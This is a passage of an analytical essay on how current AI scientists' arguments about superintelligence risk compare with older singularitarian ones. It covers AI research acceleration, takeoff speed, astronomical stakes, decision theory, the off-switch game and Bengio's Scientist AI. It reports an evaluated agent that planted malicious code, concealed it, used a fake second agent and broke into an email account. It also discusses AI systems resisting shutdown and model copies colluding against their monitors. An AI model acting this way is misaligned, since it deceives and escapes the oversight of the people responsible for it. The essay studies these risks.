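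Outside evaluators have since tried to measure the overall effect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check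 it.

A doubling is well short of an explosion, since fitting three years of progress into three months would take a twelvefold speed-up. The estimate also can't show whether the gains will compound, for the same reason that the three cases in the table look alike after six months. It does show that the feedback loop in Good's argument now exists in some form, which nobody could have said in 2014 or even in 2023.

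Evidence like this persuaded Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics impressed him most, since by the autumn of 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields, but answers that AI research hardly needs these abilities. Unlike mathematicians, who want to understand things, AI companies mostly want recipes that work, and a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas might find many of them.

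This is a good reason to expect AI research to be easier to automate than science in general. It is a weaker reason to expect fast progress, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training recipe may mean training a large model. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers would have to wait to use them.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the gains would compound. In a November discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he said the disagreement is mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of computers for long enough to produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher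 figure, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

They agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either one justifies serious planning. This is far from where the debate stood in 2008, since the sceptic in this exchange puts the odds of superintelligence before 2029 at about one in six.

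### Whether the risk depends on speed

In the older case for AI risk, speed explained how one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop its AI, and why people would have no chance to find and correct a mistake. In *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski observed that many people worried about AI had stopped relying on a sudden jump in ability but were still worried, now for other reasons. He thought they had set out the newer arguments in much less detail than Bostrom had set out the original one. He was right to find this awkward, because people who give up a premise and keep the conclusion may have found a better argument or may simply be attached to the conclusion.

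Paul Christiano had made the best-known case for a slow takeoff a year earlier. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that already changes a great deal. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He thought people could lose control even in a slow takeoff. In a 2019 essay he described a world that gradually hands its decisions to systems that pursue what people can measure, such as profits or reported crimes, rather than what they want. The systems perform well for years, so people come to depend on them, and by the time the results are clearly bad, nobody can take the decisions back.

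That argument works without an intelligence explosion, and so does Bengio's worry about people who misuse AI deliberately. Thorstad's criticism therefore seriously weakens the older case but has little effect on these. Speed still affects how large the risk is. In Bengio's 2023 formula, it matters mainly through PD, the probability that existing defences will protect people, since defenders need time to adapt. With the other three probabilities at 0.5, a PD of 0.6 gave a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a fast transition cut PD to 0.3, the risk would rise to about 26%, and if a slow one raised it to 0.9, the risk would fall to about 4%. These inputs are invented, but they show why someone could think the argument doesn't depend on speed and still consider speed the most important thing to control.

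Christiano now expects less time. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if development doesn't slow there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year is nearer 10% than 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have given a similar picture in 2016. The timing matters because superintelligence in 2027 would probably fail Christiano's own test for a slow takeoff, given that world output grows by roughly 3% a year and so takes about 23 years to double.

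A slower transition would help mainly by letting people learn from failures while the systems are still weak. Field reports that Christiano, in Toronto, described one such failure. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge. When the human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. People noticed, and they have time to respond. But a gradual transition helps only if somebody uses the extra time, and "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

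## Space settlement, uploading and utopia

The transhumanists also claimed that if superintelligence went well, people would settle the stars, live on as software, and end death and suffering. On a first reading, the scientists dropped all of this and talked about medicine and living standards instead.

In the older singularitarian case, space settlement made extinction look astronomically bad, because a galaxy can hold far more people than a planet. Uploading raised the possible population further, since software needs much less room and energy than a body, and it gave people already alive some hope of taking part in that future. The prospect of utopia was the reason to build superintelligence at all.

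### Bostrom's count of potential lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might surround each star with a planet-sized computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second. Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or less.

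All the stars together would then supply 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations a second, enough to run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom considered this conservative because other people had at least outlined the machinery.

He also made a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that software can be a person. It assumes that each star could support 10¹⁰ biological people, slightly more than live on Earth now.

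| | Minds on computers | Biological people only |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by one star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Supported by the supercluster | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

Biological people are only one part in 10¹⁵ of the larger total. Even if simulating a brain took a thousand times more computing power than Bostrom estimates, the computers would still hold a trillion times as many people as the planets. So the total depends almost entirely on whether a program can have experiences and a life worth living, which Bostrom assumes. It doesn't depend on uploading in the strict sense, because a civilisation could create new digital people without copying anybody's brain.

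The number of possible future lives doesn't affect Bostrom's main conclusion, that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose the supercluster could support *N* lives a century for a billion years, or ten million centuries. A delay of *d* centuries loses *N* × *d* lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of the total, or 100,000 × *N* lives. *N* cancels, so the safer course is worth a delay of 100,000 centuries, or ten million years, whether the people are software or biological. *N* matters only when comparing extinction prevention with other good causes, such as fighting malaria, and then only to the extent that possible future lives count morally.

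### Apotheosis and what uploading would take

Yudkowsky described what future lives might be like, whereas Bostrom counted them. Yudkowsky thought that beyond Apotheosis, a state of endless personal growth, people might set out together on some greater adventure that nobody can yet imagine. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could bear to think about child abuse, torture and old age because he was working to stop all of them permanently.

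In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) also took seriously the worry that eternal life would be dull. He argued that smarter minds tire of a given puzzle sooner but can understand many more puzzles. People, for example, get bored with problems that would occupy an ape for years, but have far more interesting ones of their own. He admitted that he had no mathematical proof. To newcomers who feared that uploads would miss eating, he replied that they could eat a million bags of potato chips in a virtual world without gaining weight, though he thought this an unenlightened way to spend eternity. Altruism troubled him more, because if nobody is ever in danger, nobody can save a loved one's life. The best substitute he could suggest was helping loved ones win very elaborate games.

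To upload a person, engineers would have to scan a brain finely enough to record its connections and their strengths, work out from the scan how the living cells behaved, and run the result on a fast enough computer. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second concerns only the computer, and the fastest supercomputers passed that speed in 2018. Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram isn't enough, either. Biologists have had one for a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they spent decades struggling to reproduce its behaviour. Even a perfect copy of a human brain might be a new person with the original's memories.

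Hinton's work suggests another difficulty with uploading. He argues that computation in the brain is "mortal", or tied to the hardware it runs on. If so, nobody can simply load what one brain has learned onto other hardware. Brown reported that Hinton said in 2023, "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us." His argument is more about how hard uploading would be than whether it is possible, since a sufficiently detailed simulation could include the quirks of a particular brain.

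### Premise or motive

People could lose control of AI even if space settlement, uploading and utopia are all impossible, since Wiener's version of the argument doesn't depend on them. An AI that wanted unlimited matter and energy might well expand to other stars, but it would have taken over the Earth first.

The prospect of space settlement, uploading and utopia motivated transhumanists to think about superintelligence decades before most computer scientists did, but the argument that the danger is real doesn't depend on it. Space settlement is a premise only in the further argument that preventing extinction matters more than practically everything else. A scientist who drops that premise can no longer use Bostrom's enormous estimates of the number of future lives at stake, but the probability of disaster stays the same.

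Yudkowsky thought in 2000 that the details of the expected benefits shouldn't matter much. He wrote that a Singularitarian who expected only faster economic growth that ends poverty and hunger should probably divide their efforts in about the same way as one who expected uploads to live in private paradises.

The scientists also kept part of the idea behind uploading, though they don't discuss uploading itself. Bengio argues that machines can match human intelligence because brains are biological machines. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to think that simulating a brain is impossible in principle, though they can still doubt that the simulation would be conscious or that engineers will ever build one.

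### More modest prizes

Russell sets aside living indefinitely and travelling faster than light as staples of science fiction that are "not yet the driving force" for progress in AI. He offers what he calls a more prosaic goal of sustainably giving everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. That would require world output to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

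He values this at $13.5 quadrillion, or about $1.7 million for each person alive. The extra income is $674 trillion a year, and at a discount rate of 5% a permanent income is worth 20 times its annual amount. If the change took ten years to phase in, the value would fall to $9.4 quadrillion, and if it took twenty, to $6.8 quadrillion.

Discounting also removes the cosmic endowment from the calculation, regardless of Russell's view of it. At 5% a year, a dollar received in a century is worth less than one cent today. Anything received in ten thousand years is divided by about 10²¹², which makes even 10³⁸ lives negligible. Bostrom's argument requires future lives to count as much as present ones, or nearly as much. Economists discount money partly because investments grow, which is no reason to discount people, so Russell's calculation, which is about investment, doesn't refute Bostrom's.

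Russell's vision is more ambitious than "prosaic" suggests. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years and needed railways, electricity and the internet. Russell expects general-purpose AI to achieve the next one by using existing technology better, and thinks that in principle everyone could command an organisation of software agents and robots. This is very close to the economic Singularity that Yudkowsky described as the weak version, so Russell kept a reduced form of the utopia.

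Bengio promises less, saying only that advances in AI could help to solve "major global challenges", in a comment quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Of these challenges, he has worked on health, through methods for discovering drugs, and on the environment, through a long survey he co-wrote in 2019 of how machine learning could help to limit climate change.

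Hinton rejects immortality. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted radical new drugs and much better cancer treatment, partly because AI can help doctors make sense of vast numbers of scans. But he told Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, that living forever "would be a big mistake", and asked whether anyone wants the world run by 200-year-old white men.

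Yudkowsky had already attacked the intuition behind such remarks in his essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism". Everybody agrees that it is good to pull a six-year-old off the railway tracks and to cure a sick 45-year-old. He argued that anyone who thinks it bad to keep a healthy 150-year-old alive must explain at what age life stops being good. Hinton's joke doesn't explain this, because it is an objection to old people keeping power, which term limits would deal with. Hinton dropped the premise but hasn't given much of an argument against it.

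Hinton agrees with Russell that visions of the distant future don't drive the field. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that company owners want short-term profits and researchers follow their curiosity. Some owners still talk about utopia. The same article describes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will take every job and that a "universal high income" will provide for everyone.

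### Scientists who kept the larger prizes

Max Tegmark, who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, Russell and Wilczek, kept all three payoffs. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, he hopes that life will spread through the cosmos and flourish for billions or trillions of years. He considers intergalactic settlement fairly simple once superintelligence exists. Light from giant lasers would push small probes to other stars, where they would build antennas to receive further instructions from home. If a probe takes 20 years to travel 10 light-years and another 10 years to build new lasers and probes, the settled region grows at a third of the speed of light.

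People could follow, transmitted as information. The AI at the destination could grow a baby from two gigabytes of genetic data, or assemble an adult with memories scanned from a person on Earth. Tegmark's estimates of computing power also exceed Bostrom's, though both are very loose. He thinks a kilogram of matter might perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, in which case 20 kilograms would match what Bostrom expected from the computer around a star.

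Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also expects a cosmic future, but mostly not for people. In *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, he told Undark that there is no "Planet B" for ordinary, risk-averse people, because nowhere else in the solar system is as pleasant as the top of Everest. He cheers on a few thrill-seekers who might settle on Mars and alter their bodies to survive there, beyond the reach of regulators. Voyages to other stars "will be a post-human enterprise" because they take too long for mortals, he says in Futurism's *Eminent Astrophysicist Issues a Dire Warning on AI and Alien Life*.

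Rees doesn't necessarily regard this as a loss. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued that we should welcome the machines' dominance if they are conscious, but that the posthuman future looks bleak if they are not. Rees went further in an interview that Faggella summarises in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, saying that the true tragedy would be to waste the chance of a more diverse future, not to lose our species. This resembles Yudkowsky's Shiva-Singularity, in which people die in the creation of something better.

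A belief about the far future affects the argument about risk here because it affects what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth, and a conscious AI that replaced people and flourished across the galaxy would count as such life. Someone who objects to the killing of eight billion people can call that outcome a disaster without further assumptions, but someone who objects on cosmic grounds must also assume that the AI would do something worthless with the stars, such as turn them into paperclips.

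In 2023 Hinton called it quite conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". This is his best-known remark about the far future, and it sounds like Rees, but Hinton meant it differently. Brown presents it as Hinton's worst case, and Hinton's other comments support that reading. When Musk told him that machines would keep people around out of curiosity, Hinton thought it "a pretty thin thread for existence to hang on", according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*.

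Hinton did keep the idea of a benevolent superintelligence. He told the Las Vegas conference that people won't be able to keep much cleverer systems submissive, and that developers should try to give them something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. Egan quotes him calling this "the only good outcome", though Hinton doesn't know how to do it technically. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that nobody should have to give up their dignity. Hinton's proposal leaves out immortality and the settlement of galaxies, but it shares the aim Yudkowsky had in 2001, which was to design a superintelligence that looks after everyone because it wants to.

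### From Nonsuppression to prohibition

Yudkowsky traced his principle of Nonsuppression to libertarian science fiction and anarcho-capitalism, and admitted that an intellectual heritage isn't an argument. His better reason was that only superintelligence could deliver Apotheosis, and people who died waiting would miss it, so a ban would take away nearly everything he hoped for.

The scientists have moved a long way from this. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by Hinton, Bengio and Russell, among many others. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Russell says it is only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

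The smaller prize doesn't by itself explain the change, because it doesn't automatically favour restraint. People who don't expect paradise lose less by waiting, but they can still lose a lot. By Russell's figures, starting the whole stream of income a year late cuts its value by almost 5%, or roughly $640 trillion. Counting income alone, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of losing everything by up to five percentage points to be worthwhile. For Bostrom's utilitarian, who has the largest prize, a one-point reduction justifies a delay of ten million years. Russell's real threshold is lower, because the income figure leaves out the people whom extinction would kill.

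Restraint seems to sacrifice less if one believes that people can have the more modest benefits without superintelligence. The statement credits "innovative AI tools" with the potential for unprecedented health and prosperity, and treats superintelligence as a separate project. Hardin describes the alternative as controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Such tools could plausibly produce cancer drugs. It is less plausible that they could produce Russell's tenfold rise in output, because he attributes that rise to the generality of general-purpose AI and expects any system that general to be far ahead of people in many areas. A long prohibition might therefore delay much of the $13.5 quadrillion.

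Scientists' hopes for the far future are also a poor guide to the policies they support. Tegmark, who voted for "embracing technology" with caution in 2017 and hoped to fill the cosmos with life, is president of the institute that published the call for a prohibition. Rees hopes for posthumans on Mars but wants the same techniques heavily regulated on Earth. Hinton had no interest in paradise in 2023, yet he told Brown's audience that although stopping AI might be rational, it was naive to expect it because companies and countries compete. Two years later he signed the call for a prohibition.

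Yudkowsky also came to support a ban, but from a different starting point. In 2016 he told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had picked up too many incompatible meanings, and that outcomes are not good by default. He still doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for long when computers were everywhere, and would have preferred a well-paid secret research project on an island. His hopes for the future were nearly as large as before. He thought literal immortality "seems hard", but mainly because the expected fate of the universe makes it difficult to live much longer than a few trillion years.

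By 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were calling for an international ban on building superintelligence, which governments would enforce by monitoring the most advanced chips. Both still wanted the future that superintelligence might make possible, and Soares has argued that a really good future will eventually need it. But they had come to believe that anyone who builds it with present methods will kill everybody, so building it sooner wouldn't save the people who would otherwise die waiting for it.

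## Decision theory

The last of the eight premises was an unorthodox decision theory, and at first glance the scientists dropped it. Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose. In the textbook version, which economists and AI researchers have used for decades, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total, or expected utility. Yudkowsky and the people around him kept this rule but thought the textbook version was wrong about what follows from a choice. In their theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory), an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of every copy of its reasoning.

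### A dilemma against an exact copy

The two approaches give the same advice in most situations. To show where they differ, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against her perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The agent's own winnings are:

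| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, an agent considers only what her action causes. Her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory instead asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. Both will reach the same conclusion, so she can only get $1,000,000 or $1,000, and she cooperates.

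The twin doesn't have to be a perfect copy. If she makes the same choice with probability *p*, a cooperator can expect 1,000,000*p* dollars and a defector 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*). Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds 0.5005. A causal theorist would reject this calculation because it treats the agent's choice as if it changed the probability of the twin's choice.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory, the other standard theory, chooses the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken, so she also cooperates. But the theory leads to strange choices in other cases. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries both causes cancer and makes people want to smoke. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refusing can't remove it. A functional agent smokes because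 the lesion, unlike a copy of her reasoning, doesn't depend on how she decides.

Most of the philosophical argument has been about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take two boxes or only the opaque one. The clear box holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both, since their choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and leave with $11,000 on average. People who take only the opaque box average $990,000. The standard defence of taking both is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that anyone can invent a case in which people are paid to reason badly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this predictor doesn't care how people reason, only which boxes they take.

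As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes, nobody disputes that people facing Newcomb's problem should bind themselves to taking one box if they can do so before the prediction is made. The dispute is about what they should do if they haven't.

### Why a self-improving machine seemed to need a new theory

A machine that can rewrite its own code can commit itself in advance to a choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined an AI that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's predictor later. If it rewrites itself now to take one box, the rewrite causes the predictor to put the million in that box, so causal decision theory recommends the change. Yudkowsky calls a theory reflectively inconsistent if an agent who follows it would rather follow another.

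He counted such a case against a theory only if the payoff depended on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. If a superintelligence threatened to kill your daughter unless you chose between boxes alphabetically, you would want to become an alphabetical chooser, but that would not be evidence against your old way of choosing.

This mattered to people who expected an AI to redesign itself many times on the way to superintelligence. Anything they proved about the first version might not hold for the version it preferred to become. In Newcomb's problem, the new version might also treat predictors differently depending on when they examined it, taking one box if that was after the rewrite and both boxes if it was before.

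*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's research agenda, starts from a more basic difficulty. A deterministic program will do exactly one thing in a given situation, but to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it did something else. If an exact copy of the program is also running, it should presumably treat the copy as acting differently too. But it's unclear how it should treat a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that could answer such questions before anyone built the machine, much as Claude Shannon had described ideal chess play in 1950, before there were good chess programs.

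They conceded that causal reasoning seemed powerful enough to support smarter-than-human AI, but worried that such an AI might systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were right.

### Trade between agents that never meet

The agenda also reports a result from 2014, when researchers had written programs that could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without exchanging messages. Each program reads its opponent's source code and uses what it can prove about the opponent to cooperate without letting a defector exploit it.

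Similar reasoning leads to what people call acausal trade. Suppose two superintelligences live in galaxies too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Each can give up one unit of what it wants to make three units of what the other wants. If both do so, each gains two units overall. A causal reasoner keeps its unit, because giving it up would not cause the other to give anything back. If each can predict the other's reasoning well enough, and gives only if it predicts that the other will give, the functional theory recommends the trade. But each must first work out, with no contact at all, that the other exists, what it wants and how it thinks, which is far more than the agent needs to know about her twin.

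Douglas Hofstadter, one of the scientists who later came to worry about AI, helped to start this line of thought. In 1983 he wrote about "superrationality", the idea that ideal reasoners in the same position will reach the same conclusion and should therefore cooperate. He had put the prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends, and fourteen of them defected. Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a formal version of superrationality. The idea played no part in the fears about AI that Hofstadter described forty years later.

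### Russell's off-switch game

Russell kept the textbook theory of expected utility. He traces it from Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth. They showed that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The machines Russell proposes still maximise expected utility, but it is people's utility, and the machines are unsure what people want.

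He and his co-authors tested this idea on a problem posed by MIRI researchers, who had asked how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. MIRI's attempt could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person approve or block it.

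Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +40 to the person with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, the same as switching itself off. If the robot defers to the person, and the person blocks the action only in the bad case, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 = 24. So the robot prefers to leave its off switch working, even though its only aim is to maximise expected utility.

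The robot benefits from letting a person switch it off because the person knows something it doesn't. If a random event such as lightning switched it off, the robot would learn nothing, so it would have no reason to allow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person never leaves the robot worse off, and leaves it better off whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

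The gain disappears if the robot is certain, because it then has nothing to learn. It shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring in the original example is worth 24 − 48*e*, or 19.2 when *e* is 10%. The two effects are worse together, as these values for the same action show:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time |
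|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 31.8 |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 35.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 36 |

At 99% confidence, the robot does better by ignoring the person. People would sometimes want that, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers can't avoid the problem by making every robot very unsure what people want, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless.

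### Objections to the off-switch game

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a little human error can be enough to make an AI act without asking. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. The assistant therefore stops asking if it thinks her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, and people mishear, lie and deceive themselves more often than that.

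Russell wanted the game to spare designers the hopeless task of writing down a correct objective. Neth's more damaging point is that once people can err, whether the machine defers depends on its starting beliefs about what they want, which are presumably just as hard to get right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake in the machine's model of human values removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

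MIRI made a similar criticism, which the blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to consult people, but only about the colour. Once it knows, it has no further use for them. A defender of Russell can rightly say that a machine that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need an off switch, but people want the switch in case the machine has learned it wrongly.

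A perfectly rational person may also lack information. Suppose a robot wants to take an action and has run a safety test that its owner hasn't seen. The owner would sensibly block the action, so a robot that expects this has a reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the robot's best strategy in such games sometimes involves avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate doesn't always help, because limited communication can make the robot defer less. A superintelligence would know a great deal that its overseers don't, so this objection gets stronger as the capability gap grows.

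Maximisation may be part of the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five of MIRI's criteria for accepting correction, across a class of environments where the agent can be shut down or can tamper with its reward. Neth also points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The off-switch game therefore establishes that a rational machine could have reason to accept correction, but it doesn't give engineers a way to build one.

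### Bengio's system without goals

Bengio also appeals to the textbook tradition, though more loosely. He wrote in 2024 that rational decision-making under uncertainty means following "scientific decision theory", and that this leads to the precautionary principle. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he applies that principle to AI because the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. The textbook rule needs a probability, so Bengio has added a rule of caution for cases where he doesn't trust the probabilities.

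His technical proposal is to build an AI that makes no choices of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, calls it Scientist AI. It forms hypotheses about how the world works, weights each by its probability given the evidence, and answers questions by averaging over them. One use is as a guardrail that vets actions proposed by other AI systems.

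Suppose an AI agent is about to install a software patch. The predictor assigns 90% probability to a hypothesis under which the patch has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 10% to another under which the chance is 20%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. If the company has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch, even though the risk under the more likely hypothesis is below the limit.

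The predictor has to be honest, and Bengio thinks ordinary training works against this because it teaches a model to imitate people, who sometimes lie. He would label the data so that if a job applicant says "I agree with you", the system records only that the applicant said so. It then looks for the best explanation, which may be that the applicant wants the job. Bengio compares this to training a psychologist instead of an actor.

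A predictor could also acquire something like a goal if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. For example, it might learn to forecast a bank run because the forecast would start one and so prove correct. *AI Safety* (2026) names "consequence-invariant training", which is meant to rule this out, as a distinctive feature of the design. The newest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), includes a theorem that limits the probability of getting a dangerous predictor. The limit depends on quantities that the paper argues should be small in practice. It covers only misalignment that arises in the predictor itself, so someone could still build a dangerous agent around a safe predictor.

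Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to try this, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. If it works, people will still need ordinary decision theory to set the guardrail's limit, because a stricter limit blocks more harm but also more useful work.

### A premise or a research programme

The argument for AI risk does not depend on the unorthodox decision theories. A machine with the wrong goals that follows causal decision theory has the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, and Soares and Fallenstein granted that it could be smarter than people. MIRI wanted the new theories to build a safe machine, so the scientists dropped a research programme rather than a premise about risk. If MIRI was right that safety requires such a theory, dropping it makes the problem harder to solve and would be a reason to worry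 more.

A good reply from people who still care about these questions is that AI systems will face the copy dilemma far more often than people do. Bengio himself expects companies to run hundreds of thousands of copies of one model. *notes on can you control the past* argues that an agent's decision algorithm is much smaller than the whole agent and exists in many more places, so even systems that aren't exact copies might face the dilemma too.

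Suppose a company uses two copies of a model to check each other's work, and both want more freedom than the company allows. Each gains a little trust by reporting the other, whatever the other does, but both gain far more if neither reports. Copies that follow causal decision theory would report each other, while copies that reason as Yudkowsky recommends would keep quiet, even without communicating. Causal decision theory, which MIRI considered defective, would therefore be safer for the company. This problem doesn't depend on the possibility of trade between galaxies, and researchers could test how existing models behave in such a situation.

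Bostrom published his own variant of Newcomb's problem in 2001, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves out noncausal decision theories. The paper covers only "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would understand and not find outlandish. It excludes "arcane" ones, which also include trade between superintelligences, aliens and theology. Bostrom still calls the arcane considerations "relevant and important", but omits them because they are harder to grasp and would obscure simpler points. Russell and Bengio may have omitted them for the same reason, or because they see no merit in them.

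## The strength of the case when only living people count

Of the premises the scientists dropped, the cosmic endowment has the largest effect on how much AI risk matters. Bengio, Hinton and Russell seldom mention it in public and appeal mostly to the interests of people alive now, who are far fewer than the future people that endowment could support. Bostrom himself considered early on what difference it makes to count only the living.

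### The argument from astronomical stakes

If humanity survives, far more people could live in the future than are alive now, even if nobody ever leaves the Earth. If a good life counts equally whether it belongs to someone alive today or to someone who may never exist, extinction would destroy nearly all the value there could ever be. On this argument, even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, is worth more than almost any other good deed.

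In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) used a deliberately low estimate of future lives that leaves out space settlement and digital minds. A billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would therefore save 100 million lives on average. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that altruists maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

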